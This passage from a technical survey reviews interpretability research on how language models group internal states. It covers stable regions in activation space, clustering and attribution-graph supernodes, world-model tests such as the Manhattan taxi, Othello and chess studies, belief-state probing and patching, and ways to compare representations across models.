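Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions of activation space in which small changes barely alter the output. They took the activations A and B of two prompts, at the last token after the first layer, and moved from A to B along a straight line in 50 steps. At each step they inserted the intermediate vector into the run on the first prompt and measured

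$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

where F(X) is the last-layer activation that results from inserting X.

One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve starts flat, jumps, and is flat again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations lie in different stable regions with a narrow boundary between them. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve is nearly straight, which they take as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

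A straight line is weak evidence that two states share a region. The plots show d(α) divided by d(1), which removes the size of the total change, and untrained networks also give nearly straight lines even though they have no stable regions. A small d(1) would be better evidence.

The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. Steeper average curves could mean sharper boundaries or more regions. Two-dimensional maps of OLMo-7B's activation space show a smooth gradient before training and patches with increasingly sharp borders later. In a few maps, regions appear to split during training.

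Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow meaning, but their examples also fit a simpler explanation, which is that after one layer an activation may still mostly reflect its own token. Prompt pairs with very steep curves ended in different tokens, while pairs with shallow curves ended in the same token even when the rest had nothing in common, as with "And when the" and "how much I am in the". The experiment also keeps the first prompt's activations at all earlier positions, so it compares two vectors within a single context.

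The study covers only a few fairly small models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they do not explain why Gemma differs.

### Stable regions and linear regions

Earlier research divided activation space more finely. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. All inputs with the same pattern of on and off neurons form a linear region, or polytope, within which the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. For example,

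$$f(x)=\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,x-2)$$

is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. It has three linear regions, two of them flat. All of the change happens inside the middle one, so two states in the same linear region can have quite different outputs.

Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gates (units that control what passes through the MLP) in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had different signs at the two ends of the line. Hundreds or thousands did, although the line typically crossed only one stable-region boundary. They call the count a weak lower bound on the number of linear regions crossed. It leaves out the other layers and any gate that flips and flips back.

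*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) examined where the flat stretches come from, using a few prompt pairs in GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer flattened the curve at both ends and sharpened the jump. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the flat stretches completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Neurons also changed sign more often per unit of distance near the jump. A stable-region boundary may therefore be a place where many linear-region boundaries lie close together.

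### How far a region extends

A stable region has no single radius, because the output responds much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early-layer activations towards chosen directions and recorded the angle at which a late layer had changed by a set amount. On one output measure, the most and least responsive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70.

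They also compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. If each direction alone reaches the boundary at angle α₀, their model predicts that an equal mixture reaches it at an angle α with

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\sin\alpha_0.$$

With p = 2, mixing makes no difference. For directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p averaged 2.42, so the sine has to be about 6% larger when they are mixed. For random directions, p was close to 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as evidence that the network corrects small errors while staying responsive to meaningful directions, but they accept that the flat stretches could have another cause.

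They found this pattern in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. That makes it less likely that Gemma models in general lack stable regions, but the method was different, so the result is not a direct retest of the 2024 exception.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed along circles in activation space, using newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. The speed usually rose to a peak, called a barrier, between two activations from real text, but usually not between two synthetic activations with matching statistics. Barrier height separated real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no flat stretches around synthetic activations in GPT-2.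 These results are a reason to start a search for regions from recorded activations.

The number of regions depends on the directions a researcher examines. Two unrelated activations usually have a barrier between them. But along the directions that separate English, Chinese and Greek text in Llama, Finlayson and colleagues found just one low-speed basin per language. They then moved English activations to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the most probable next token became Chinese in 77.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% when they used a fixed step size tuned in advance. The improvement is modest, and they describe their work as largely exploratory.

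None of these experiments yields a partition. A straight-line test is not transitive, because in a crescent-shaped region the straight lines from A to B and from B to C may stay inside while the line from A to C leaves the region. Allowing any connecting path within the region makes the test transitive, but brings back the problem of long chains of small steps.

### Regions of nearby activations

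Clustering groups activations by position and does not require running the model again for each comparison. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used mixtures of factor analysers, which describe the activations at one layer as K overlapping clouds. An activation x in cloud k has the form

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon.$$

The centroid μ_k is the centre of the cloud, and the columns of W_k are the main directions in which its members vary. The vector z gives the position of x along those directions, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. The probability that x belongs to cloud k is

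$$r_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_j,C_j)},\qquad C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi,$$

where π_k is the cloud's share of the data, 𝒩 is the density of a normal distribution and Ψ is the covariance of the noise. Assigning each activation to its most probable cloud gives a partition.

The cloud a point most likely belongs to depends on each cloud's shape as well as its distance from the point. For example, two equally common clouds on a line might be centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3 and at 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The point 2.8 is nearer to the second centre, but it belongs to the first cloud with a probability of about 0.66 because the second cloud is much narrower.

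Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve mixtures to activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds, with ten directions per cloud. Some clouds are narrow, such as one in Llama centred on the token "National". Its directions separate uses with words like "League" and "Football" from uses with words like "Congress" and "Commission". Other clouds are broad, such as one that covers genres of film and fiction.

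As the number of clouds grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow and reflected token type, while most of Llama's stayed broad and reflected meaning even with 32,000 clouds. The cause is unknown. Shafran and colleagues suggest differences in normalisation and attention design but did not test this, and the models also differ in size.

The partition also depends on K, which the researcher chooses. One concept can spread over several regions. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a neighbourhood for emotions. Of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

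The invented multiple-choice case resembles a real result for these mixtures. Shafran and colleagues tested whether interventions on parts of the mixture could control which answer position Gemma pointed to in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 80% with both the centroids and the variation within regions, but 39% with the centroids alone. So knowing an activation's region often isn't enough to tell which answer the model will give. For the continent of a named entity, the centroids alone did as well as the two together, at 86%.

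### Groups with the same role

Grouping by role starts from a description of how a model reaches one particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. The units of this component are called features, and an attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the output on a given prompt.

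These graphs have too many nodes to read, so researchers combine features with similar roles into supernodes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the supernodes include "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes how researchers do this by hand. They inspect each feature's activations on many examples, group features by intuition, and revise the groups by trial and error. The paper cites an estimate that this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

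A supernode merges several variables into one, whereas the classes in the previous sections merge several values of one variable. To get classes of states from supernodes, a researcher still has to decide which levels of activity count as the same, for example by treating the "Texas" supernode as either active or inactive.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping for MLP neurons. For each neuron and prompt, they estimate how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token. Two neurons then have an input similarity a and an output similarity c, both cosine similarities with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is the harmonic mean,

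$$S=\frac{2ac}{a+c},$$

averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear. Spectral clustering turns these similarities into a chosen number of groups.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. This matters because Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that respond to the same input but push the output in opposite directions. With 64 groups, hardly any pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% under ordinary k-means clustering. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for compact, distinct clusters, was only 0.19.

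Language models can also group features using written descriptions of them. The method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) costs about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a dense one. The paper reports a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. The descriptions may not show that two features have opposite effects on the output, so these groups need the same checks as any others.

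### Checking a role by intervention

Arora and colleagues checked their groups on the Dallas question by setting all the neurons in one group to zero. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the group "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing most other groups had little effect.

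A group's label can be wrong even if switching the group off has a large effect. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led the same model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced this to 0%, but the researchers think the group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general.

The effect also doesn't show that the members are interchangeable, since one neuron could be responsible for all of it. Researchers can test this by switching off random halves of the group and comparing the effects. They also need a control for the size of the intervention. The fuller paper on probe prompting, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), suppresses the features related to one entity, amplifies those related to another, and compares the result with that of the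 same intervention on influential features chosen without regard to their labels. Users of Neuronpedia, a public interpretability platform, can steer whole supernodes this way without writing code.

### Choosing a method

Stable regions are useful for researchers who want to know whether noise or a deliberate edit will change a model's output. Mapping them takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among 1,000 states, with 50 steps per pair, takes about 25 million partial runs of the model, and the results hold only for the chosen layer and contexts.

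Mixtures of factor analysers suit a first survey of what a layer represents across a large body of text, because they can sort millions of activations with little compute. They are a poor choice for deciding which states are interchangeable, since a small difference within a region can reverse the model's answer. A researcher can cluster first and then interpolate or swap between members of the same region, especially those that lead to different outputs.

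Grouping by role is useful for working out how a model arrives at a particular answer and which parts to change to alter that answer. The groups depend on the prompts used to form them, so neurons grouped together for questions about state capitals may have to be separated for other questions.

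## Checking a model's own grouping against known states

For a board game, a street map or a synthetic process, researchers know the true state after every sequence of tokens. They can therefore check whether a model separates sequences that lead to the same state or groups together sequences that lead to different states. The true states are the Myhill–Nerode classes or causal states defined earlier, so the check compares sequences by their whole futures, not just their next tokens.

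### Why legal next tokens are a weak test

The simplest check is whether a model's most probable next token is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every sequence, it also accepts exactly the legal sequences. But a model can be almost perfect at predicting legal next tokens and still encode no information about the states.

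Their example is cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the whole board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, it has 1,001 possible heights, and the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 0.993.$$

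Any move is legal in these states. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the board therefore produces a legal move in over 99% of states, even though it puts all states in a single class.

States in this game often differ only in which moves become illegal much later. Suppose two boards are the same except that column 1 has room for four more disks on the first board and three on the second. No continuation of three or fewer moves distinguishes them, but playing four disks in column 1 does, because the fourth is legal only on the first board.

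The Myhill–Nerode boundary collects such continuations. Let L^W(q) be the set of sequences that are legal from state q in the true process W. The boundary between q₁ and q₂ is

$$\mathrm{MNB}^W(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\ldots a_k\in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2):\ a_1\ldots a_j\in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2)\ \text{for all } j<k\}.$$

Each sequence in the boundary is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, but would be legal from both without its last token. For the two boards, the boundary contains 1, 1, 1, 1 and also 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. It does not contain 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, because the first four moves already distinguish the boards. The boundary in the other direction is empty, since every sequence that is legal on the fuller board is also legal on the emptier one.

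### Compression and distinction

A language model gives almost every token a nonzero probability, so comparing the sequences it accepts with the legal ones requires a cutoff. Vafa and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. They write L^m(s) for the sequences that model m accepts after sequence s, and define the model's own boundary, MNB^m(s₁, s₂), in the same way as the true boundary.

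The compression metric uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so the true boundary between them is empty. The model scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty, and 0 if it accepts any continuation after the first sequence that it rejects after the second. The final score averages these results over many states.

The distinction metric uses sequences s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states q₁ and q₂. Write B^W for the true boundary between the states and B^m for the model's boundary between the sequences. Let A^W contain every continuation that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and let A^m contain every continuation that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. The metric has two parts:

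$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B^W\cap A^m|}{|B^W|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B^m\cap A^W|}{|B^m|}.$$

Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing the two sequences. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as distinguishing that truly are. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board treats all sequences alike, so it has perfect compression but a recall of 0.

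Nobody can enumerate these boundaries for a transformer, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair. Sampling can miss compression errors but cannot create false ones, so the compression scores are upper bounds. The cutoff, however, can overstate errors, because a token with a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after the other counts as a full error. Vafa and colleagues also tried other cutoffs and acceptance rules, but Balogh and Jelasity (2026) still object in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that any such threshold is ad hoc.

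### The Manhattan taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". The true state is the current intersection and the destination, so 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

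| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent by the usual measures. The first also found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs, but it passed the compression test for only a tenth of the states. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state as equivalent. Its compression score would have been 100% if the test had compared only the next token.

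Vafa and colleagues exposed the errors with detours, replacing some of each model's moves with random legal ones and checking whether it still reached the destination by a valid route. The shortest-path model succeeded 99% of the time without detours, 69% with 1% of its moves replaced, 8% with 10% replaced, and never with 50% replaced. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time with 50% of its moves replaced and 74% with 75% replaced. Robustness to detours therefore followed the distinction scores more closely than the compression scores, since the random-walk model was robust despite failing compression for half the states.

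Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. This map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

The same paper tested general language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of only 0.21. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this score is weak evidence about current models.

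### Later sequence tests

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the probability cutoff by testing for soundness. A model is sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence that leaves a legal move to make. They had an adversary play legal moves as White against a chess model and counted how often the model eventually made an illegal move. Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering the states, because a model can play legally without distinguishing every position.

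None of their 24 models was sound. The most effective adversary chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Against a model trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Each failure is a concrete counterexample, but it does not show which positions the model confuses.

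In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training so that the transformer also learns to make its final-layer vectors predictable. A small network is trained to compute the next vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this network and the next-token predictions are both exact, each vector contains all the information from past tokens needed to predict future ones. This is because one can then generate the whole future from the vector alone, by repeatedly choosing a token and updating the vector. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because the model can use attention to look up earlier tokens when needed.

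Teoh and colleagues report better results than ordinary training on several benchmarks, including the taxi task. Their theorem ensures that different states remain distinct, but not that equivalent states are merged, because a vector that stores the entire prompt also contains everything relevant to the future. Any pressure to merge equivalent states must come from something else, such as the limited size of the network that predicts the next vector.

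Researchers can also measure compression and distinction using activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of MLP neurons that two prompts activate in models that write out intermediate steps. It divides the number of neurons that both prompts activate by the number that at least one activates. If two prompts each activate 8 neurons and share 6, the ratio is 6/10. Compression is this ratio for prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is one minus the ratio for prompts that lead to different states. This version needs no probability cutoff for sequences, but it counts every neuron equally, whether or not that neuron affects the output.

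### Adapting a model to new tasks

All these tests study a model on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead look at how a model generalises when it learns something new. If it groups sequences by their true state, then learning a label for one sequence should carry over to other sequences that lead to the same state. The procedure has four steps:

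1. Give each true state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 sequences with the labels of their states.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let φ(x) be the true state after sequence x, and let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after training on dataset D. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) are

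$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big(m_D(x_i)=m_D(x_j)\mid\varphi(x_i)=\varphi(x_j)\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big(m_D(x_i)=m_D(x_j)\mid\varphi(x_i)\neq\varphi(x_j)\big).$$

The probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of sequences. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect model would score 0.5 on the raw D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is the best score. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, while a model that guesses at random has a high D-IB and a low R-IB.

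Vafa and colleagues used two test cases, a walker on a line with five positions and the board game Othello. The walker starts at position 1 and the tokens are left, stay and right, so the sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3. In Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. The team trained five kinds of network to predict the next token in each domain and compared them with networks that learned the labels without this pretraining. Each cell in the table below gives R-IB, then D-IB.

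| Network | Five positions, untrained | Five positions, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346, 0.749 | 0.574, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.990 | 0.632, 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456, 0.718 | 0.782, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.681 | 0.563, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.742 | 0.483, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.843 | 0.703, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.771 | 0.571, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.929 | 0.682, 0.728 |
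| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.785 | 0.617, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.896 | 0.653, 0.694 |

RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state. The two Mamba designs also carry a fixed-size state. All the pretrained networks chose legal tokens at least 99% of the time.

On the line, pretraining helped every network treat sequences with the same state alike, and it helped every network except the transformer distinguish sequences with different states. On Othello, it lowered D-IB for all five networks. R-IB rose for most of them, so their answers went from near-random to agreeing more often in general. The transformer's D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624 without a compensating rise in R-IB, which hardly changed.

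The Othello scores should be read with caution because they come from boards within the first ten moves and depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. Going from 10 to 500 examples lowers the transformer's R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raises its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. Random labels are also an odd task for a game with so many boards, because a model that represents every square correctly but predicts similar labels for similar boards would lose points on D-IB without having confused any boards. The five-position task avoids this problem, since 100 examples almost certainly include every position, and the transformer still did poorly there.

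Pretraining also helped when the new task was a natural function of the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so its activations must have provided useful information about the board. The low D-IB is evidence about how the transformer generalises from a few arbitrary labels, and does not show that the information is missing.

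### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their models group together all states with the same set of legal next tokens, a grouping called the next-token partition. On the line with five positions, this partition has three classes: position 1, where "left" is illegal; position 5, where "right" is illegal; and the three positions in between. In Othello, it groups together different boards that allow the same moves.

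The first evidence came from Mamba models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board. The predicted board was often wrong in places but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true one, and errors of this kind don't hurt next-token prediction.

The paper then splits D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal tokens and one for pairs with different legal tokens. A model that leans towards the next-token partition should score lower on the first than on the second.

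| Network | Five positions: same legal tokens | Five positions: different legal tokens | Othello: same legal moves | Othello: different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The difference has the expected sign in all ten comparisons. Vafa and colleagues call it statistically significant for every model but do not show the test. If the two scores are treated as independent, the published standard errors imply that the transformer's gap is about 3.6 standard errors on Othello but only 1.6 on the line. A test that paired the scores might be more sensitive.

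These figures support a tendency, but they don't fully explain the transformer's low score. Its overall D-IB on Othello is 0.624, and its score for pairs of boards with different legal moves is 0.625. If both numbers come from the same sample, pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of it, so merging those pairs explains very little of the shortfall from 1. The transformer's grouping must also leave out differences that matter for the next token, or else follow some other rule.

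### Belief states with the same next-token distribution

Experiments on small random processes suggest the opposite. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Random–Random–XOR, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has seen only the first bit of the current group. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit determines how the third will depend on the second.

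An observer who doesn't know where the groups begin has to infer it from the sequence. The process has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same next-token distribution. If η is the current belief, written as a row vector of probabilities over the hidden states, then seeing token x changes it to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another and producing x. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues used this formula to compute the correct belief for every input, then fitted a linear probe from the transformer's activations to these beliefs.

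The distance between two beliefs as read by the probe closely followed the distance between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. It followed the distance between the corresponding next-token distributions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The activations thus distinguish beliefs that the next-token partition would merge.

The probe succeeded only when it received the activations of all layers at once, and it failed when it received only those of the final layer. This makes sense because a distinction that does not affect the next token can disappear by the final layer, as long as earlier layers keep it available for later positions. A researcher who had probed only the final layer would have concluded that the transformer merges these states.

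In a second process, Mess3, different beliefs generally give different next-token distributions, and the final layer was enough to recover the beliefs. The true beliefs form a fractal, which a linear projection of that layer's activations reproduced. The fractal appeared gradually in training, and the projection also reproduced it on inputs that were not used in the fit. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projection collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure could not have produced the fractal by itself. They did not test whether the model uses these beliefs.

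### Patching beliefs about interacting agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, ran such a test on transformers that predict two interacting agents. Each agent is a small random automaton whose outputs are the other's inputs. An observer who sees all the outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents can update each belief separately, because the joint belief stays a product of the two. If both agents have three memory states and the second has three possible actions, separate beliefs take 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 numbers instead of the 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 needed for a joint belief.

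A linear probe on the final layer recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. In belief patching, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represents one agent's belief with the belief from a different sequence and left the other agent's part unchanged. They compared the resulting next-token distribution with the exact distribution for the new combination of beliefs. Patching closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited model's prediction and the exact distribution, and partial edits gave intermediate predictions. The same method could not effectively steer some other processes.

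The same pattern held for larger groups of agents. With three to five agents passing messages around a circle, the number of main directions in the transformer's activations was within one of the number needed to represent separate beliefs. Representing joint beliefs would have taken 2.5 to 11 times as many.

Hiding one agent's outputs from the observer can destroy this separation. Ehrlich and colleagues call this coarse-graining, although it removes tokens from the data rather than merging internal states. The observer's beliefs about the two agents then become correlated. For example, the observer may believe that both agents are in the same mode, or that they are in opposite modes. Either belief can leave a 50% chance that each agent is in a given mode, but the two beliefs lead to different predictions. A researcher who grouped states by the separate belief about each agent would merge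 the two cases.

In one experiment, hiding either agent's outputs raised the number of dimensions needed for exact prediction from 8 to about 22. The number of main directions in the trained transformers also rose, though less neatly, from an average of 16 to 27. Simplifying the observed behaviour can therefore make the correct grouping of internal states more complicated.

### Why the results differ

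The results conflict partly because the tests measure different things. A linear probe can ignore most of an activation, so it can show that states with the same true belief have something in common even if the rest of the activation differs in ways that influence the output. Compression and R-IB penalise those differences. In Vafa and colleagues' random-walk taxi model, for example, a probe found the current intersection for 99% of examples, but the compression score was 0.50.

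Size alone cannot explain why the results of Shai and colleagues differ from those of Vafa and colleagues. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states. Vafa and colleagues varied the length of the line from two to five positions and found that R-IB and D-IB dropped as it grew, but five positions is no larger than the Random–Random–XOR process, which has five hidden states. Shai and colleagues point out that for any realistic board game, the space of beliefs has more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer would have to compress it. Distinctions that rarely affect the next token might be lost first, though nobody has shown this.

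Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a chess model depends on the board that a probe reads from its activations. One of their adversaries chose moves that maximized the probe's error. If the model relied on the same board, these moves should have caused many illegal replies. For all 12 models trained on random games, they caused fewer illegal replies than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board plays no causal role in most of their models. This adversary provides only indirect evidence because it changes the game rather than the activations. Belief patching provides a direct test, but only for much smaller processes.

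A model may also use a state at one point and lose it later. Ehrlich and colleagues cite Pereira and Zuidema (2026), who found that models working on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle represented it accurately but did not maintain that representation throughout their reasoning. Reinserting the earlier representation restored part of their performance.

Among the pretrained networks on the five-position line, the transformer had the lowest R-IB and the lowest D-IB. This fits Teoh and colleagues' argument that attention removes the need to summarise the past. On Othello, however, the transformer had the highest R-IB of the five, and recurrent networks also had low scores. Shai and colleagues expect belief states in any network trained to predict well, and they cite a project that found them in recurrent networks.

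The training data explanation has the clearest support, though the results do not all agree. Vafa and colleagues (2024) compared two Othello transformers, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic model. Players in championship games choose good moves, so training on those games does little to teach a model to separate illegal moves from legal but bad ones.

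In chess, by contrast, Balogh and Jelasity's next-token model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of games against an opponent that moved at random, while the one trained on 10 million random games did so in 67%. The type of training game may not explain the whole gap, because the datasets differ in size and a stronger player may checkmate a random opponent sooner, leaving fewer chances for an illegal move.

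None of these studies combined belief probes, patching and adaptation tests on the same trained model. The five-position line would be a convenient task for this, because the true state after any sequence is known exactly and a modest-sized transformer can learn it. A researcher could check whether patching the position changes the next token in a model whose fine-tuned predictions still confuse positions 2, 3 and 4.

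## Deciding whether two models group states alike

For most tasks nobody knows the true states, so researchers can only compare one model with another. If both models already have a partition, researchers can check whether the two partitions group the same pairs of prompts together. Suppose one model sorts the five prompts in the background section into {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and another sorts them into {A, B}, {C} and {D, E}. The models agree on eight of the ten pairs. They disagree on A–C and B–C, which only the finer partition separates.

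Often researchers have not yet partitioned the states into groups, so they have to compare activations directly. The coordinates of separately trained models have no shared meaning. The third entry of one model's vectors may correspond to the seventh entry of the other's or a mixture of many entries. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes of coordinates to ignore.

### Which changes to ignore

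Suppose two prompts give the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the first coordinate gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{2\cdot 2+1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5}=0.6.$$

Halving the next layer's weights on the first coordinate undoes the doubling, so the output stays the same for every input. A comparison based on angles would still find a difference between the two versions of the network. The example assumes that the next operation is linear. A normalisation step in between would be affected by the stretching, because it depends on the vector's length.

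The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls two sets of activations equivalent if some transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other. A group includes a transformation that changes nothing, an inverse for each transformation, and the result of applying any two in sequence, so this equivalence is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The smallest group the survey lists contains only permutations, which reorder the neurons. Orthogonal transformations also include rotations and reflections, and preserve all distances and angles. Invertible linear maps also include stretching and shearing, which can change distances and angles.

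As in the example, the argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that a following linear layer can undo it. Klabunde and colleagues also report two objections. The first is that training depends on such maps, even if the finished network's output does not. The second is that if the vectors have more entries than there are prompts, almost any two sets of activations count as equivalent. For instance, with 200 prompts and 768 entries per vector, an invertible linear map can turn any set of 200 linearly independent vectors into any other such set.

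The choice also affects groups found by distance. In the earlier multiple-choice example, each state had a coordinate t for the topic and b for the answer, and clustering by distance grouped the states by topic. Multiplying b by 1,000 changes the states to (0, 100), (0, −100), (10, 100) and (10, −100), and clustering then groups them by answer. A later layer could divide b by 1,000, so the rescaled network would behave identically to the original. Grouping by behaviour gives the same classes in both networks, because an invertible map relabels states without merging any.

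### What the common measures ignore

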